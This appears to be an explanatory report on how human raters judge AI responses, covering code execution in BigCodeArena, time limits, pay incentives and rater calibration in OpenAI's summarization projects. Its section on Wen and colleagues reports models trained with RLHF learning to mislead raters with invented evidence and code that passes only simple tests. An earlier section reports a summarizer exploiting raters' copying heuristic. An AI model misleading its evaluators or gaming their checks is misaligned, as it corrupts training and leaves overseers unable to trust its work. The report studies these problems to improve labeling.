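Checking every sentence the way DeepMind's raters did, at four minutes each, would take 80 minutes for a 20-sentence response and more than two and a half hours for a pair. If people checked only the sentences that the AI was unsure about, and that share matched DeepMind's 15%, they would check about three sentences per response, which would take 12 minutes. With this method, the developer would also have to run the AI on every sentence, 50 times each if it measured confidence as DeepMind did, and people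 would not catch the AI's confident mistakes.

Even with quotes and search results, the rater would still have to weigh any errors against the response's other qualities. It would make sense to collect the factual checks first, then give them to whoever makes the overall choice.

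## Running the code before voting on it

Raters can check a program by running it, whereas checking a fact requires evidence from outside the response. Most chat interfaces show code only as text, so raters have to work out what it does by reading it. *BIGCODEARENA* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public site that runs the code before asking for a vote.

### How the site works

A visitor types a request, such as a travel-planning page or a solution to a textbook algorithm problem, and two unnamed models answer. The site extracts the code from each reply, installs the packages it needs, and runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the program from affecting anything else. The visitor then sees both results side by side, which may be web pages, games or printed output. Visitors can click through the programs, edit the code and try other inputs before they choose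 a winner, declare a tie or mark both as bad. They can also vote on correctness, efficiency, explanation, maintainability and interface design.

Visitors see neither result until both models have finished writing and both programs have finished running. Zhuo and colleagues worried that visitors would otherwise favor whichever result appeared first, the opposite of the bias Scale AI found for ordinary chat replies.

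The site ran ten models from February 2025, and newer models have since overtaken all of them. In five months it recorded 14,123 sessions from more than 500 internet addresses. Visitors got free use of the models but no pay, and 15 volunteers with programming experience contributed longer conversations. Zhuo and colleagues then discarded every session that had only one exchange or in which nobody ran the code. That left 4,731 votes, or about one for every three sessions.

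### What the test of LLM judges measured

The main evidence in favor of execution comes from 15 language models that served as judges. Each model saw the visitors' requests and the two final responses, and picked a winner or a tie. It did this once with the code alone and once with the results of running it, which included printed output, error messages and screenshots. These are four of the judges' accuracies:

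| Judge | Code only | Code and results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 63.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7% | 66.2% |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3% | 46.8% |

Thirteen of the 15 judges did better when they saw the results of running the code. The other two, both InternVL3 models, did worse overall but improved on problem-solving requests (from 50.7% to 54.5% for the larger one). On web design, the larger one fell by 17 points. Problem-solving programs usually print text, while judges see web pages as screenshots, so these two models probably had trouble with the images.

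"Accuracy" here means the share of cases in which the judge matched the visitor's vote, and visitors voted after seeing the programs run. A judge given the execution results has more of the information the visitor had, so it should match the visitor more often whether or not the visitor was right. If a visitor picked an attractive page with a broken form, the judge was counted as correct for picking it too. The test therefore shows that execution results help a model predict these votes, but not that they help it identify the better program.

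The judges probably learned more than how the programs looked. The seven proprietary models gained about nine points on average on problem solving, where there is little to look at, and about six on games. Zhuo and colleagues describe the gains on problem solving as smaller, but their figures for these models don't support this. Findeis and colleagues' test on hard programming problems is better evidence that execution helps LLM judges, because those problems had known correct solutions.

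### No one voted without running the code

To measure how much running code improves human labels, researchers would need a group that judges the same programs without running them. Zhuo and colleagues had no such group, and they filtered out votes cast without running the code. They cite earlier research on how programmers read code to support the claim that people misjudge code they haven't run.

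Zhuo and colleagues checked the votes they kept by having two programmers with more than five years' experience relabel 470 of the sessions, with up to ten minutes for each. The programmers matched the original vote 80.4% and 86.0% of the time (kappa 0.61 and 0.72) and each other 83.2% of the time (kappa 0.67). This is good agreement for preference labels, and it suggests that a judge scoring 66% still has room to improve. But both programmers also ran all the code, so their agreement doesn't show what execution added. Zhuo and colleagues attribute most of the remaining disagreement to pairs in which both programs worked but handled inputs or errors differently.

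The model rankings weakly suggest that votes cast after running the code still measure something other than correctness. The site's ranking correlated at 0.68 with Chatbot Arena's coding ranking, where visitors vote on a static display, but only at 0.43 with BigCodeBench, which runs each program against tests. These correlations are very uncertain because they cover ten models at most. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the low figure to BigCodeBench covering only Python.

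### Programmers choosing among AI suggestions

Experiments with programmers come closer to the missing comparison. *GazePrinter* (2026) describes an older experiment in which 34 programmers studied a Java project of 59,000 lines. Those with a tool that showed what the program did as it ran answered questions about it faster and more accurately. But they only had to understand the code, not judge whether it was correct.

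Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, had 15 programmers choose among AI suggestions for three short Python functions. Each function came with five suggestions, one of them correct. Each programmer used a different assistant for each function. One assistant listed the suggestions. Another first showed two tests written by GPT-3.5, each with an input and a claimed output, and asked whether the function should pass them. It then ran the suggestions and removed those that conflicted with the programmer's answers. A third showed only the input and asked the programmer to supply the output.

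| Assistant | Correct choices | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions only | 40% | 328 seconds |
| Programmer accepts or rejects tests | 84% | 284 seconds |
| Programmer supplies the outputs | 64% | 254 seconds |

Only the difference between the first two accuracies was statistically significant, and none of the time differences were. Each row covers 15 attempts, so the percentages are rough.

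Programmers could run the code with all three assistants, so the study measures the value of ready-made tests and a shorter list. The tests usually cut the list from five suggestions to three or four, which would raise a random guess's chance of success only from 20% to between 25% and 33%. Most of the gain therefore probably came from the tests rather than the shorter list.

The mistakes show why being able to run the code isn't enough. On one function, three of the programmers who saw only suggestions chose wrongly. One never ran any code, and the other two wrote tests that missed the bug. On another function, two programmers tested only the suggestions that already looked right.

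*Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways to see a program run. Nine people had an ordinary Run button, and eight had an editor that continuously displayed the value of each variable next to the code. Everyone reviewed five AI suggestions for each of two tasks. All six failures to judge the suggestions correctly came from people with the Run button, three on each task. With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = .206 for each task). Completion times did not differ significantly either.

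One task was to find the most common pair of letters in a string and resolve ties alphabetically. None of the five suggestions was correct. Three people accepted one that got ties wrong. One hadn't run it, and the other two had run a single suggestion on the example input without noticing that the input contained a tie. One of those two had also trusted a code comment about resolving ties alphabetically.

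Both experiments suggest that a rater needs a test that exposes the error, and that the test's output is useful only if the rater knows what it should have been. Neither experiment was designed to measure agreement between programmers.

### Tests that are themselves wrong

If ready-made tests help so much, a developer could have a model write them for every pair. Raters would then have to notice wrong tests, which can make a correct program fail. Fakhoury and colleagues found that people sometimes get the expected output wrong too. For a function that returns the smallest number missing from a list, counting from zero, half the programmers who had to supply the answer for [1, 2, 4, 6] wrote 3 instead of 0, and the assistant then removed the correct suggestion. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed answer accepted it, though they might also have accepted 3.

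*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 86 Python programmers judge assertions written by language models. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a condition is false. The assertions in this study stated general conditions that a function's output should meet. For example, if a function reports that two numbers in a list are close together, the assertion might check that the list contains such a pair. One model-written version skipped pairs of equal numbers, so it would wrongly fail a correct program on the list [1, 1, 5].

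Programmers recognized correct assertions 74% of the time and incorrect ones 49% of the time, with confidence of about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Written explanations of the assertions didn't help overall, and poor explanations made people more confident.

At those rates, human review only modestly lowers the share of wrong assertions. If 20% of a model's assertions are wrong, programmers would accept about half of those and about three-quarters of the correct ones, so around 15% of the accepted assertions would still be wrong. Concrete examples are probably easier to check than general conditions. For one of Fakhoury and colleagues' functions, both tests had the wrong expected output, and everyone asked to accept or reject them noticed. It therefore seems better to give raters specific inputs and outputs, written or checked by someone who has solved the task, than to have them approve a model's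 assertions.

### What running the code leaves unchecked

Many people who run code check only that it runs. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), researchers mentioned running the code and seeing no errors in 52.8% of their accounts of how they verified AI-written code. They mentioned inspecting the output in only 22.5% and a set of tests in 2.8%. Visitors to BigCodeArena spent 30 seconds or less in 72% of 5,557 recorded interactions with the programs, and more than two minutes in 5.5%. Half a minute is enough to see whether a page loads and a button responds, but not to try an empty form, a leap year or a list with duplicate entries.

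The site instructed models writing in languages such as C++ and Java to include example test cases and print the results, so the model also chose what the visitor saw. A program that works on the model's examples can still fail on others, and visitors had to edit the code to test it further. If developers train on such votes, models may learn to pass only the simple tests that raters tend to try.

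Some faults rarely show up when a program runs. A login page that stores passwords unencrypted looks the same as one that protects them, and a program may work perfectly even if nobody could extend it later. The optional votes on efficiency and maintainability cover some of these faults, but visitors have to read the code to judge them. The site also told models to put everything in a single file, so its votes provide little evidence of how well a model organizes a larger project. Raters would need separate questions for these qualities, and checking security probably requires a specialist or an automated scanner.

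### An attractive interface as a new cue

Running the code makes some superficial cues less important, such as a confident explanation or tidy comments, but it adds others, such as colors, animation and layout. Web design accounted for 36.1% of the requests on BigCodeArena, games for 16.0%, creative coding for 8.0% and diagrams for 3.1%, so appearance could influence votes on well over half of them.

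Appearance is often part of what the user wants. One visitor asked for an event planner, tried the form, then called the interface "very boring looking" and asked for emojis and brighter colors. A response that added them was following the request. But appearance can mislead a visitor who wants something that works and judges whether it does by how it looks. In an invented example, two loan calculators both display a monthly payment. The plain one is correct, while the other has an animated chart but uses the wrong interest rate, so its payment is 6% too low. A rater who enters one loan sees a plausible payment from each, and the animated page looks better.

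Zhuo and colleagues didn't vary appearance while keeping function fixed, so their data can't show how often this happens. Their two benchmarks for language models also use different criteria. In the test above, the instructions tell judges that complete and accurate implementation of the requested features matters most. In the second benchmark, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet compares programs for 600 requests, the instructions say that interface and user experience matter most for web pages. A developer who wants raters to judge content should decide what to reward before collecting labels.

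Removing a program's styling is riskier than removing bold text from prose, because the buttons may not be usable without the layout. A simpler protocol would give raters a few inputs with known answers, ask whether each program gets them right, and only then ask which program is more pleasant to use. For the loan calculators, one worked example would reveal the wrong payment.

### Sandboxes, waiting and unsafe code

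BigCodeArena supports ten programming languages and eight ways to run or display a program, each with its own build tools. The site installs 101 common Python packages in advance to shorten the wait, fetches others as needed, and creates a fresh sandbox for each run. It limits time and memory so that a faulty program can't run forever. Zhuo and colleagues don't give a cost per vote. A sandbox company donated the computing credits and the voters were unpaid, so a developer who had to pay for both would spend more.

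Visitors wait for both models to respond and then for both programs to run. Zhuo and colleagues found remote sandboxes so slow and restrictive that they built their own system on local machines for the 600-request benchmark. A developer using paid raters could give them other work during the wait or run both programs before assigning the pair.

A program can also fail because the sandbox lacks a package or feature the code needs. The instructions for the 600-request benchmark tell the LLM judge not to penalize such failures. Human raters need the same instruction and a way to tell a sandbox failure from a bug, or they will mark down correct code. Having an engineer review failed runs before raters see them would help, but it would add a step.

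The code may be harmful. BigCodeArena runs visitors' programs in single-use remote sandboxes, and Zhuo and colleagues still say they cannot rule out malicious code. Raters should never run responses directly on their own computers, so even a small labeling project needs a sandbox.

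## More time per judgment

Visitors to BigCodeArena usually spent half a minute or less with a program, and the lawyers who compared legal documents spent about two minutes on each pair. At that speed raters have to skim. Giving raters more time is simple because it needs no new tools, but researchers have rarely tested it directly.

### The same questions in 45 seconds and without a limit

The clearest comparison comes from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a reading test with multiple-choice questions about stories and articles averaging 5,159 tokens, or roughly 3,900 words. Crowd workers answered every question under two sets of rules. In the speed check, five raters read the question and its four options, then had 45 seconds to answer. They could skim the passage or search it for keywords, but it disappeared after 40 seconds. In the untimed check, three to five raters read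 the whole passage carefully and answered all 20 questions about it, which took 50 to 60 minutes.

The hurried raters chose the correct answer 48.2% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. Individual raters without a time limit matched the reference label 91.2% of the time, but this slightly overstates their accuracy because the reference label was the majority answer of those same raters and the question's writer. Pang and colleagues therefore gave 367 of the questions to new raters, three per question, whose answers did not count toward the reference labels. The majority answer among the three was correct 93.5% of the time.

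Pang and colleagues called a question hard if most of the hurried raters got it wrong but the untimed raters had found it clear and agreed on an answer. Of the 6,737 questions, 49.9% were hard. With no time limit, the new raters got 89.1% of the hard questions right and 97.0% of the others.

Collecting more hurried labels would not have closed the gap. The majority answer of the five hurried raters was right on only about half the questions, no better than one hurried rater alone. Combining labels worked better in *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (2024), where crowd workers classified images under a limit on viewing time and several workers' labels together recovered much of the lost accuracy. People who see an image briefly probably make different mistakes, which cancel out, but if no rater has reached the relevant page of a story, combining their answers can't supply the missing information.

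The 43-point gap probably overstates how much extra time would help in ordinary labeling. Pang and colleagues paid writers a $1.20 bonus for each clear question that most hurried raters got wrong, so the writers had a reason to write questions that are hard to answer quickly. Most AI responses are also much shorter than these passages.

The cost comparison, by contrast, makes extra time look cheaper than it would be for raters comparing responses. Including bonuses, the hurried raters earned about 33 cents per answer and the untimed raters about 73 cents, a little more than double. But one reading of a passage served 20 questions, whereas a rater who compares two responses reads them for a single label. If each answer had required its own reading, it would have cost more than $4, assuming a reading speed of 250 words a minute and the untimed raters' average pay of $15.96 an hour.

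### One minute or two

Smaller increases in time may not improve accuracy. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used questions from the same collection, cut to two options each, and in pilot rounds limited raters to 60, 90 or 120 seconds with the passage. Several raters had said they needed more than 60 seconds, but raising the limit to 90 improved accuracy only very slightly, and raters were slightly less accurate at 120 seconds than at 90. The limits changed between rounds and applied to different questions, so the comparison is imperfect, but a large effect would probably have been visible.

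In the main experiment, with 194 other raters and a 90-second limit, most raters submitted an answer before the timer ran out. Raters who spent longer on average were no more accurate.

Parrish and colleagues concede that 120 seconds may still have been too short. Nobody can read 3,900 words in two minutes, so raters searched for keywords under every time limit, and a second minute of searching added little. In the untimed check, raters could read the story. Extra time may therefore help very little until raters have enough of it to do something new, and then help a lot. For AI responses, that might mean enough time to look up one doubtful claim.

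Showing raters better material helped more than giving them an extra minute. Raters who saw the passage along with short quotes that a person had selected from it were 4 to 10 points more accurate than those who saw only the passage, depending on how Parrish and colleagues had picked the wrong option. They were also faster, with a median of 54 seconds instead of 69. Adding written arguments for each option did not help further. DeepMind's fact-checking raters also benefited more from seeing the evidence than from seeing someone's case for a conclusion.

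### Misled within the time limit

Readers often cite an experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) as a warning about hurried raters. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) usually means training an assistant on a reward model's scores. Wen and colleagues trained two small, long-outdated models this way and had people judge their answers before and after.

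The first model answered questions from QuALITY, again with two options, and wrote an argument for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes with the passage to decide which option was correct. The second model wrote Python programs for algorithm problems. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run it on tests they wrote. The reference labels came from QuALITY's untimed raters for the questions and from each problem's full set of tests, 34 on average, for the programs.

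| Task and training signal | Rater errors, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, reward model from untimed judgments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passage questions, reward model from Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column counts only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but raters approved the models' answers 6 to 14 points more often. In the first row, raters did worse than chance after the model was trained. Many of the trained model's arguments used invented evidence or misleading passages from the text, and they were self-contradictory less often than before training.

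Raters used the full three minutes on the passage questions, so they might well have used more. But everyone had the same limit, and the experiment can't show whether ten minutes would have protected them. Even with three minutes, raters who read the untrained model's arguments were wrong on more than 40% of its answers. Parrish and colleagues' raters, who had 90 seconds and no argument to read, were wrong on 30% to 38%. The raters and questions differed, so this is only a hint that a bad argument can reduce accuracy more than an extra minute or two of reading improves it.

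The reward models' training data also makes it hard to blame hurried labeling. The reward model in the first row was trained on judgments of answers that came with written arguments, by people who were told to do their best and had no time limit. The one in the second row was trained on votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena. Raters' error rate rose by 15.6 points with the untimed labels and 7.4 points with the arena votes, although the share of wrong answers they accepted rose by about 24 points with both. If hurried labels had taught the assistant to mislead, the untimed labels should have done less harm. The untimed raters may have fallen for weak arguments too, or the reward model may have imitated them imperfectly and the assistant learned to exploit its mistakes. The untimed data also consisted of arguments about the same kind of questions, so it may have been better practice for writing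 persuasive ones.

Raters accepted wrong answers much less often when Wen and colleagues used a more accurate training signal, rewarding the models only for correct answers. Extra time is therefore worth paying for if it makes the labels more accurate, but the untimed labels show that removing the time limit doesn't guarantee that.

### Simple tests don't improve with time

The programming result depends on how raters checked the code. In a pilot, they wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded the code-writing model for passing the two easiest tests of each problem. It learned to do well on easy tests, and its wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that a rater wrote, whereas before training they typically failed the first one. One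 rater was completely certain that a program was correct after it passed four tests, but it passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests.

The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled conditions, so raters had to rely on their tests. They spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more varied tests, but still made more mistakes. More time would probably have helped little without better tests.

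Wen and colleagues chose the training reward to resemble what raters do. Its correlation with raters' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between raters. Because the reward stood in for raters' actual labels, the experiment shows what could happen if a developer trained on this kind of checking.

### How raters read two responses

De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded how raters spend their time in *Tracing How Annotators Think*. They blurred each prompt and its two responses, so raters had to move the mouse over the words to read them. Three hundred people on Prolific each judged ten pairs of responses, and three people judged each of the 1,000 pairs. Each rater earned $3 for the ten pairs and a tutorial. Each pair averaged 356 words, including the prompt.

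Raters often decided before they finished reading. They skipped more words toward the end of a response, and more in the response they rejected (about 22 words) than in the one they chose (about 16). In the opening pasta example, the wrong boiling point is in the last bullet, where raters are least likely to look.

Raters reread something in 54% of judgments. They most often reread the response they ended up choosing (38.4% of judgments) and less often the rejected one (25.4%). When they reread anything, they usually looked at their chosen response last, which De Langis and colleagues interpret as a final confirmation. If so, some of the extra time in a longer judgment goes to confirming a choice rather than checking the preferred response for errors.

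Agreement between raters was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to kappa) of 0.25. The new labels matched the dataset's original ones 59% of the time. Raters who agreed with each other were more likely to have reread something. Those who disagreed read more slowly (338 milliseconds per word instead of 315) and went back and forth between the two responses more often. They probably read more slowly because the choice was close.

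De Langis and colleagues had no reference labels, so they could measure agreement but not accuracy. The mouse tracking also slowed people down and may have changed how they read. De Langis and colleagues suggest asking comprehension questions about the later parts of responses, which would make raters spend some of their time on text they now skip.

### Slow and fast answers as evidence

Older crowdsourcing studies suggest that developers can discard very fast labels but have little reason to give slower ones more weight. In *The Effect of Class Imbalance and Order on Crowdsourced Relevance Judgments* (2016), workers who judged the relevance of 30 documents in under 500 seconds, or less than 17 seconds each, had accuracy below 80%. Above that threshold, time was a poor predictor of quality. A minimum time can therefore catch people who click at random, but it can't identify careful raters.

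The relationship between time and accuracy also varies from item to item. In *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (2015), workers matched names in text to web entries. Those who took longer were more accurate on some items and less accurate on others, and on some items time made no difference. The pattern depended on how difficult the item was. Someone who takes a long time over an easy item may be confused or may have taken a break.

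People spend more time judging longer texts, but not as much more as careful reading would require. In a study described in *Hear Me Out* (2023), people took about 10 seconds to judge a 100-word document and about 25 seconds to judge a 1,000-word one. Reading 1,000 words in 25 seconds would mean reading 2,400 words a minute, roughly ten times normal speed. Raters may give longer responses very little extra scrutiny unless the protocol asks for it.

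Raters differ so much in speed that a single time cutoff would be unfair. For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people compared 60 pairs of 450-word stories on six qualities, with up to ten minutes per pair. The overall median was 5.2 minutes, but individual raters' medians ranged from 1.8 to 7.0 minutes. The fastest rater kept a steady pace, and excluding this person changed the results about as much as excluding some of the slowest raters.

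Response time could also indicate how strongly a rater preferred one response. Psychologists have found that people tend to choose faster when one option is clearly better. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) used this information to train reward models. Their method compares a rater's times only with that rater's other times, since some people are always slow. It then trains the model to predict a larger difference in score for pairs that the rater decided quickly. In simulations with artificial response times, the method needed 61% to 83% as much data as ordinary Bradley-Terry training to do equally well.

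The method performed poorly with real response times, which came from MultiPref, a collection of preference labels from 227 crowd workers with four labels per pair. When Kaufmann and colleagues instead used agreement among the four raters as the sign of a strong preference, the reward model gained 3 points on an outside benchmark. They suspect that MultiPref's additional questions, about reasons and separate qualities, lengthened the recorded times and hid any connection with preference strength. Most of the protocols described so far would have the same problem, because asking for separate ratings or excerpts also adds time unrelated to how close the choice was. Response times might still be informative where raters only click on the better response.

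### Pay per item discourages checking

Most crowd workers earn a fixed amount per item, sometimes with a bonus for a correct answer. If a rater receives a base payment $b$ and a bonus $c$ for being right, and is right with probability $a$ after $t$ seconds, the average hourly pay is

$$3600 \times \frac{b + c\,a}{t}.$$

Parrish and colleagues paid $0.15 per question plus $0.40 for a correct answer, a bonus made large to discourage guessing. A rater who took 90 seconds per question and was right 65% of the time earned $16.40 an hour. Doubling the time to 180 seconds would cut that to $11 an hour, even if every answer were right. A higher time limit on such a task therefore mainly benefits raters who are willing to earn less.

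Bonuses can also distort what raters report. For each program, Wen and colleagues paid $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence and $1 for a wrong one. A verdict given with 75% confidence earned $4 if correct and $2 if wrong, and "unsure" earned $2. If a rater thinks a verdict has probability $p$ of being right, the expected payment is $1 + 8p$ dollars for claiming certainty and $2 + 2p$ for claiming 75% confidence. Certainty pays more whenever $p$ is above one in six, which is always true for a rater who picks the likelier verdict. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn that the confidence figures aren't true probabilities. The scheme would not suit a developer who wants raters to admit doubt so that doubtful cases can get a longer look.

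Pang and colleagues' untimed raters had stronger reasons to be careful. More than half of their pay came from bonuses, and anyone whose accuracy fell below 75% in a round lost access to further work, so spending longer on a passage could protect future earnings. The raters still agreed with the reference labels only 91.2% of the time, and Pang and colleagues removed 11 people for low accuracy.

Paying raters for the allotted time removes the conflict, but it also removes the reward for speed, so they might use the time for something else. Workers in *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* seemed to prefer shorter limits, though they were classifying images, which is much less demanding than checking an argument.

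Longer judgments may also tire people, but there is little evidence on this. Parrish and colleagues' raters were about 4 points more accurate on their last ten tasks than on their first ten, so practice outweighed any fatigue, but each task lasted about a minute. Comparing 60 pairs of stories at 5.2 minutes per pair takes more than five hours, and a steady pace over that time doesn't show that the raters stayed attentive.

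### When raters use extra time for checking

In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) randomly assigned 393 participants either 10 or 30 minutes to read seven documents about a water contamination dispute and write an essay on whether the city should accept the polluter's offer. The documents included a leaked cost estimate and a campaign group's pamphlet. Pay for the whole session rose with time, from $4 to $8. Some participants could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o for the entire task, some only for the first or last third, and some not at all.

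With 30 minutes instead of 10, participants were generally better at judging whether each document was relevant, trustworthy, or for or against the offer. Raters need similar skills to weigh search results. The essays earned points for valid arguments, references and judgments about sources. People who started without the chatbot wrote much better essays with more time, while those who had it from the start improved little and remembered the documents no better. With 10 minutes, those who had the chatbot from the start wrote the better essays.

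The participants were not comparing AI responses, so the study is only indirect evidence about labeling. It suggests that raters who consult a language model from the beginning, as Skywork's protocol allowed, might spend any extra time on the model's account instead of the evidence. A developer could ask raters to form a judgment before opening the assistant. Participants' ratings of their own thinking barely differed between conditions, so asking raters whether they had enough time is unlikely to show whether they did.

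Raters seem most likely to check when they have to submit the result, as when McDonnell and colleagues required relevance judges to copy excerpts. Extra paid time therefore probably works best when raters must also submit the result of a check, such as a source or a test result for one doubtful claim.

Few if any published experiments have randomly assigned time budgets to raters of AI responses. A developer can run a small one by randomly assigning raters to groups that get two, five or ten paid minutes per pair of responses. Every group rates the same pairs, some of which contain known errors. If the ten-minute group labels many pairs differently but catches no more of the known errors, its raters are using the extra time to reconsider their choices rather than to check the responses.

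## Training raters and checking them against reference labels

Extra time doesn't help raters who are applying the wrong standard. A developer can teach them the right one before they start, then compare their labels with reference labels to see whether the teaching worked. OpenAI moved toward this approach between its 2019 and 2020 text summarization projects. The models are outdated, but the projects show how light supervision can fail and how much effort closer supervision took.

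### Raters who rewarded copying

For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. Scale AI supplied raters, who read a text and chose the best of four summaries. OpenAI gave Scale AI a few lines of instructions and about 100 comparisons that the researchers had labeled. Raters had to choose summaries that were useful, accurate and understandable on their own, and penalize any information that wasn't in the text. The instructions didn't mention copying from the text.

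After training on 60,000 labels, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, doing so 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. But they preferred the first three sentences of the text to the model's summary for 55% of the posts and 60% of the articles.

Raters had some reason to like copied sentences, which are usually true to the source. When the researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model, the post supported every claim in 26 of the copying model's summaries, compared with 8 from a model trained to imitate human summaries. But Ziegler and colleagues didn't think this explained why raters also ranked copied text so far above human-written summaries. They suspected that some raters mainly checked whether the words appeared in the source,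 which is quick to do. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2*, a post about the project, also warns that the model may have exploited raters' reliance on simple heuristics.

To check quality, Scale AI taught the task to a few trusted raters, collected items on which several of them agreed, and hid these items in everyone else's work. It dropped raters who did badly on them. The checks mostly measured agreement with the trusted raters, though Scale AI sometimes compared labels with a few from OpenAI's researchers. If the trusted raters were also looking for copied text, anyone who did the same would have passed. The check items came from the untrained model, so they became easier to recognize as the trained model's summaries changed.

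The problem was worse because the model trained on labels as they came in. By the time Scale AI identified a poor rater, some of that person's labels had already been used in training.

### OpenAI's second attempt

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, first compared many summaries themselves. They then hired a few raters to do the same, discussed the disagreements, and wrote instructions for a larger group. The instructions listed six qualities of a summary in rough order of importance, starting with whether it represented the post well and including accuracy and concision.

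OpenAI hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, according to its post *Learning to summarize with human feedback*. New raters completed paid training on a shared set of summary comparisons. For some, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept the raters who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.

During the main labeling, raters read each summary before they saw the post and wrote down what they thought it meant. This exposed ambiguities they might have missed if they already knew the story. They then compared the two summaries on a nine-point scale. Between 10% and 20% of each rater's comparisons came from a pool that other raters also labeled, so OpenAI could show raters where they had disagreed. Researchers occasionally labeled comparisons too, to measure how often each rater agreed with them. The researchers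 also answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and video calls, and dismissed the raters who did worst.

Raters' standards can also drift over a long project. To catch this, OpenAI had raters in most batches compare human-written summaries with those of a model it had not trained on raters' labels. A change in how often raters chose the human-written summaries would probably have meant that their standards had changed, but the proportion stayed about the same.

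All this took thousands of hours of rater time and a significant amount of researcher time for a dataset of 64,832 comparisons. Even two thousand hours would average nearly two minutes for each pair of very short summaries.

### Agreement in the two projects

The raw agreement rates aren't comparable, because two people guessing at random would agree 25% of the time when choosing from four summaries and 50% of the time when choosing from two. The table therefore also gives the share above guessing, calculated with the kappa formula using these rates as the chance agreement. All the figures are for Reddit posts.

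| Who agreed | 2019, best of four | Share above guessing | 2020, better of two | Share above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater and researcher | 38% | 0.17 | 77% | 0.54 |
| Two raters | 46% | 0.28 | 68.6% | 0.37 |
| Two researchers | 61% | 0.48 | 73% | 0.46 |

Researchers agreed with each other about equally often in both projects, so the task probably hadn't become much easier to judge. In 2019, raters agreed with researchers far less than researchers agreed with each other, but in 2020 they agreed with researchers at least as much. The 2019 raters also agreed with one another more than with the researchers, as people would if they shared a shortcut that the researchers didn't use, while the 2020 raters agreed more with the researchers than with one another.

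The 2019 pattern is only suggestive, because the 38% has a margin of error of about five points. (The main text of the 2019 paper gives 46% as the agreement between raters and researchers, but this is probably the agreement between two raters, taken from the wrong row of its table.) The 77% comes from comparisons between summaries by one small model. Stiennon and colleagues estimate that raters agreed with researchers about 73% of the time across the whole training set.

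### What changed in the model

Training on the new labels no longer pushed the model strongly toward copying. Stiennon and colleagues measured the share of a summary's two-word sequences that also appeared in the post. This was 46.0% for the larger model, slightly below the 48.9% for a model of the same size trained only to imitate human summaries. It was 53.3% for the smaller model, slightly above the 49.0% for the imitation-only model of its size.

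Raters' preferences also seem to have changed. In 2019, raters chose the first three sentences of a Reddit post over the human-written summary 97% of the time. In 2020, extracts like these did poorly on Reddit posts. On news articles, the new raters still preferred the first three sentences, so the researchers read 143 of those comparisons. In the 20 where raters most strongly preferred the extract, they found that 13 of the human-written summaries left out a key point and 10 added information that wasn't in the article. They concluded that the raters had mostly judged reasonably.

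Even after training, raters tended to choose longer summaries, and the model learned to write up to the length limit. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones about 70% of the time, or 65% after a correction for length. In a more direct test, some raters edited summaries to improve them, and others compared the edited and original versions without knowing which was which. The second group chose the edited version 88.6% of the time when the edit had made the summary longer and 76.2% when it had made it shorter. Some of that gap may be justified, since adding a missing fact can improve a summary more than cutting a few words.

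OpenAI changed much more than the training of raters between the two projects, so training can't take all the credit for the better summaries:

- The models were larger, at up to 6.7 billion parameters instead of 774 million.
- Labels arrived in large batches, which left time to check them before training.
- Raters compared two summaries instead of four, worked for hourly pay, and wrote down their first interpretation of each summary.
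- The researchers filtered the posts for quality and kept only those with human-written summaries of 24 to 48 tokens.
- The model learned to imitate human summaries before it learned from raters' labels.

The last of these alone could explain the drop in copying. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues had also tried starting from a model that imitated human summaries. Whole-sentence copying on Reddit fell from 71% to 6%, with the same light supervision of raters.

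The rise in agreement is better evidence for the new procedure, but it combines the effects of teaching raters and selecting them. Dismissing weak raters raises average agreement even if nobody learns anything. Removing labels afterward was less useful, since the reward model didn't improve when Stiennon and colleagues left out raters with poorer agreement.

### Calibration training step by step

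This kind of preparation is usually called calibration. For AI responses, a developer would first collect examples at each level of the rating scale, with reference labels and written reasons. For example, OpenAI's instructions for scoring the accuracy of summaries described scores of 1, 4 and 7, and limited the score to 5 if a summary made any claim that wasn't in the post, however small. Raters can use a rule like this to decide how much an error should count.

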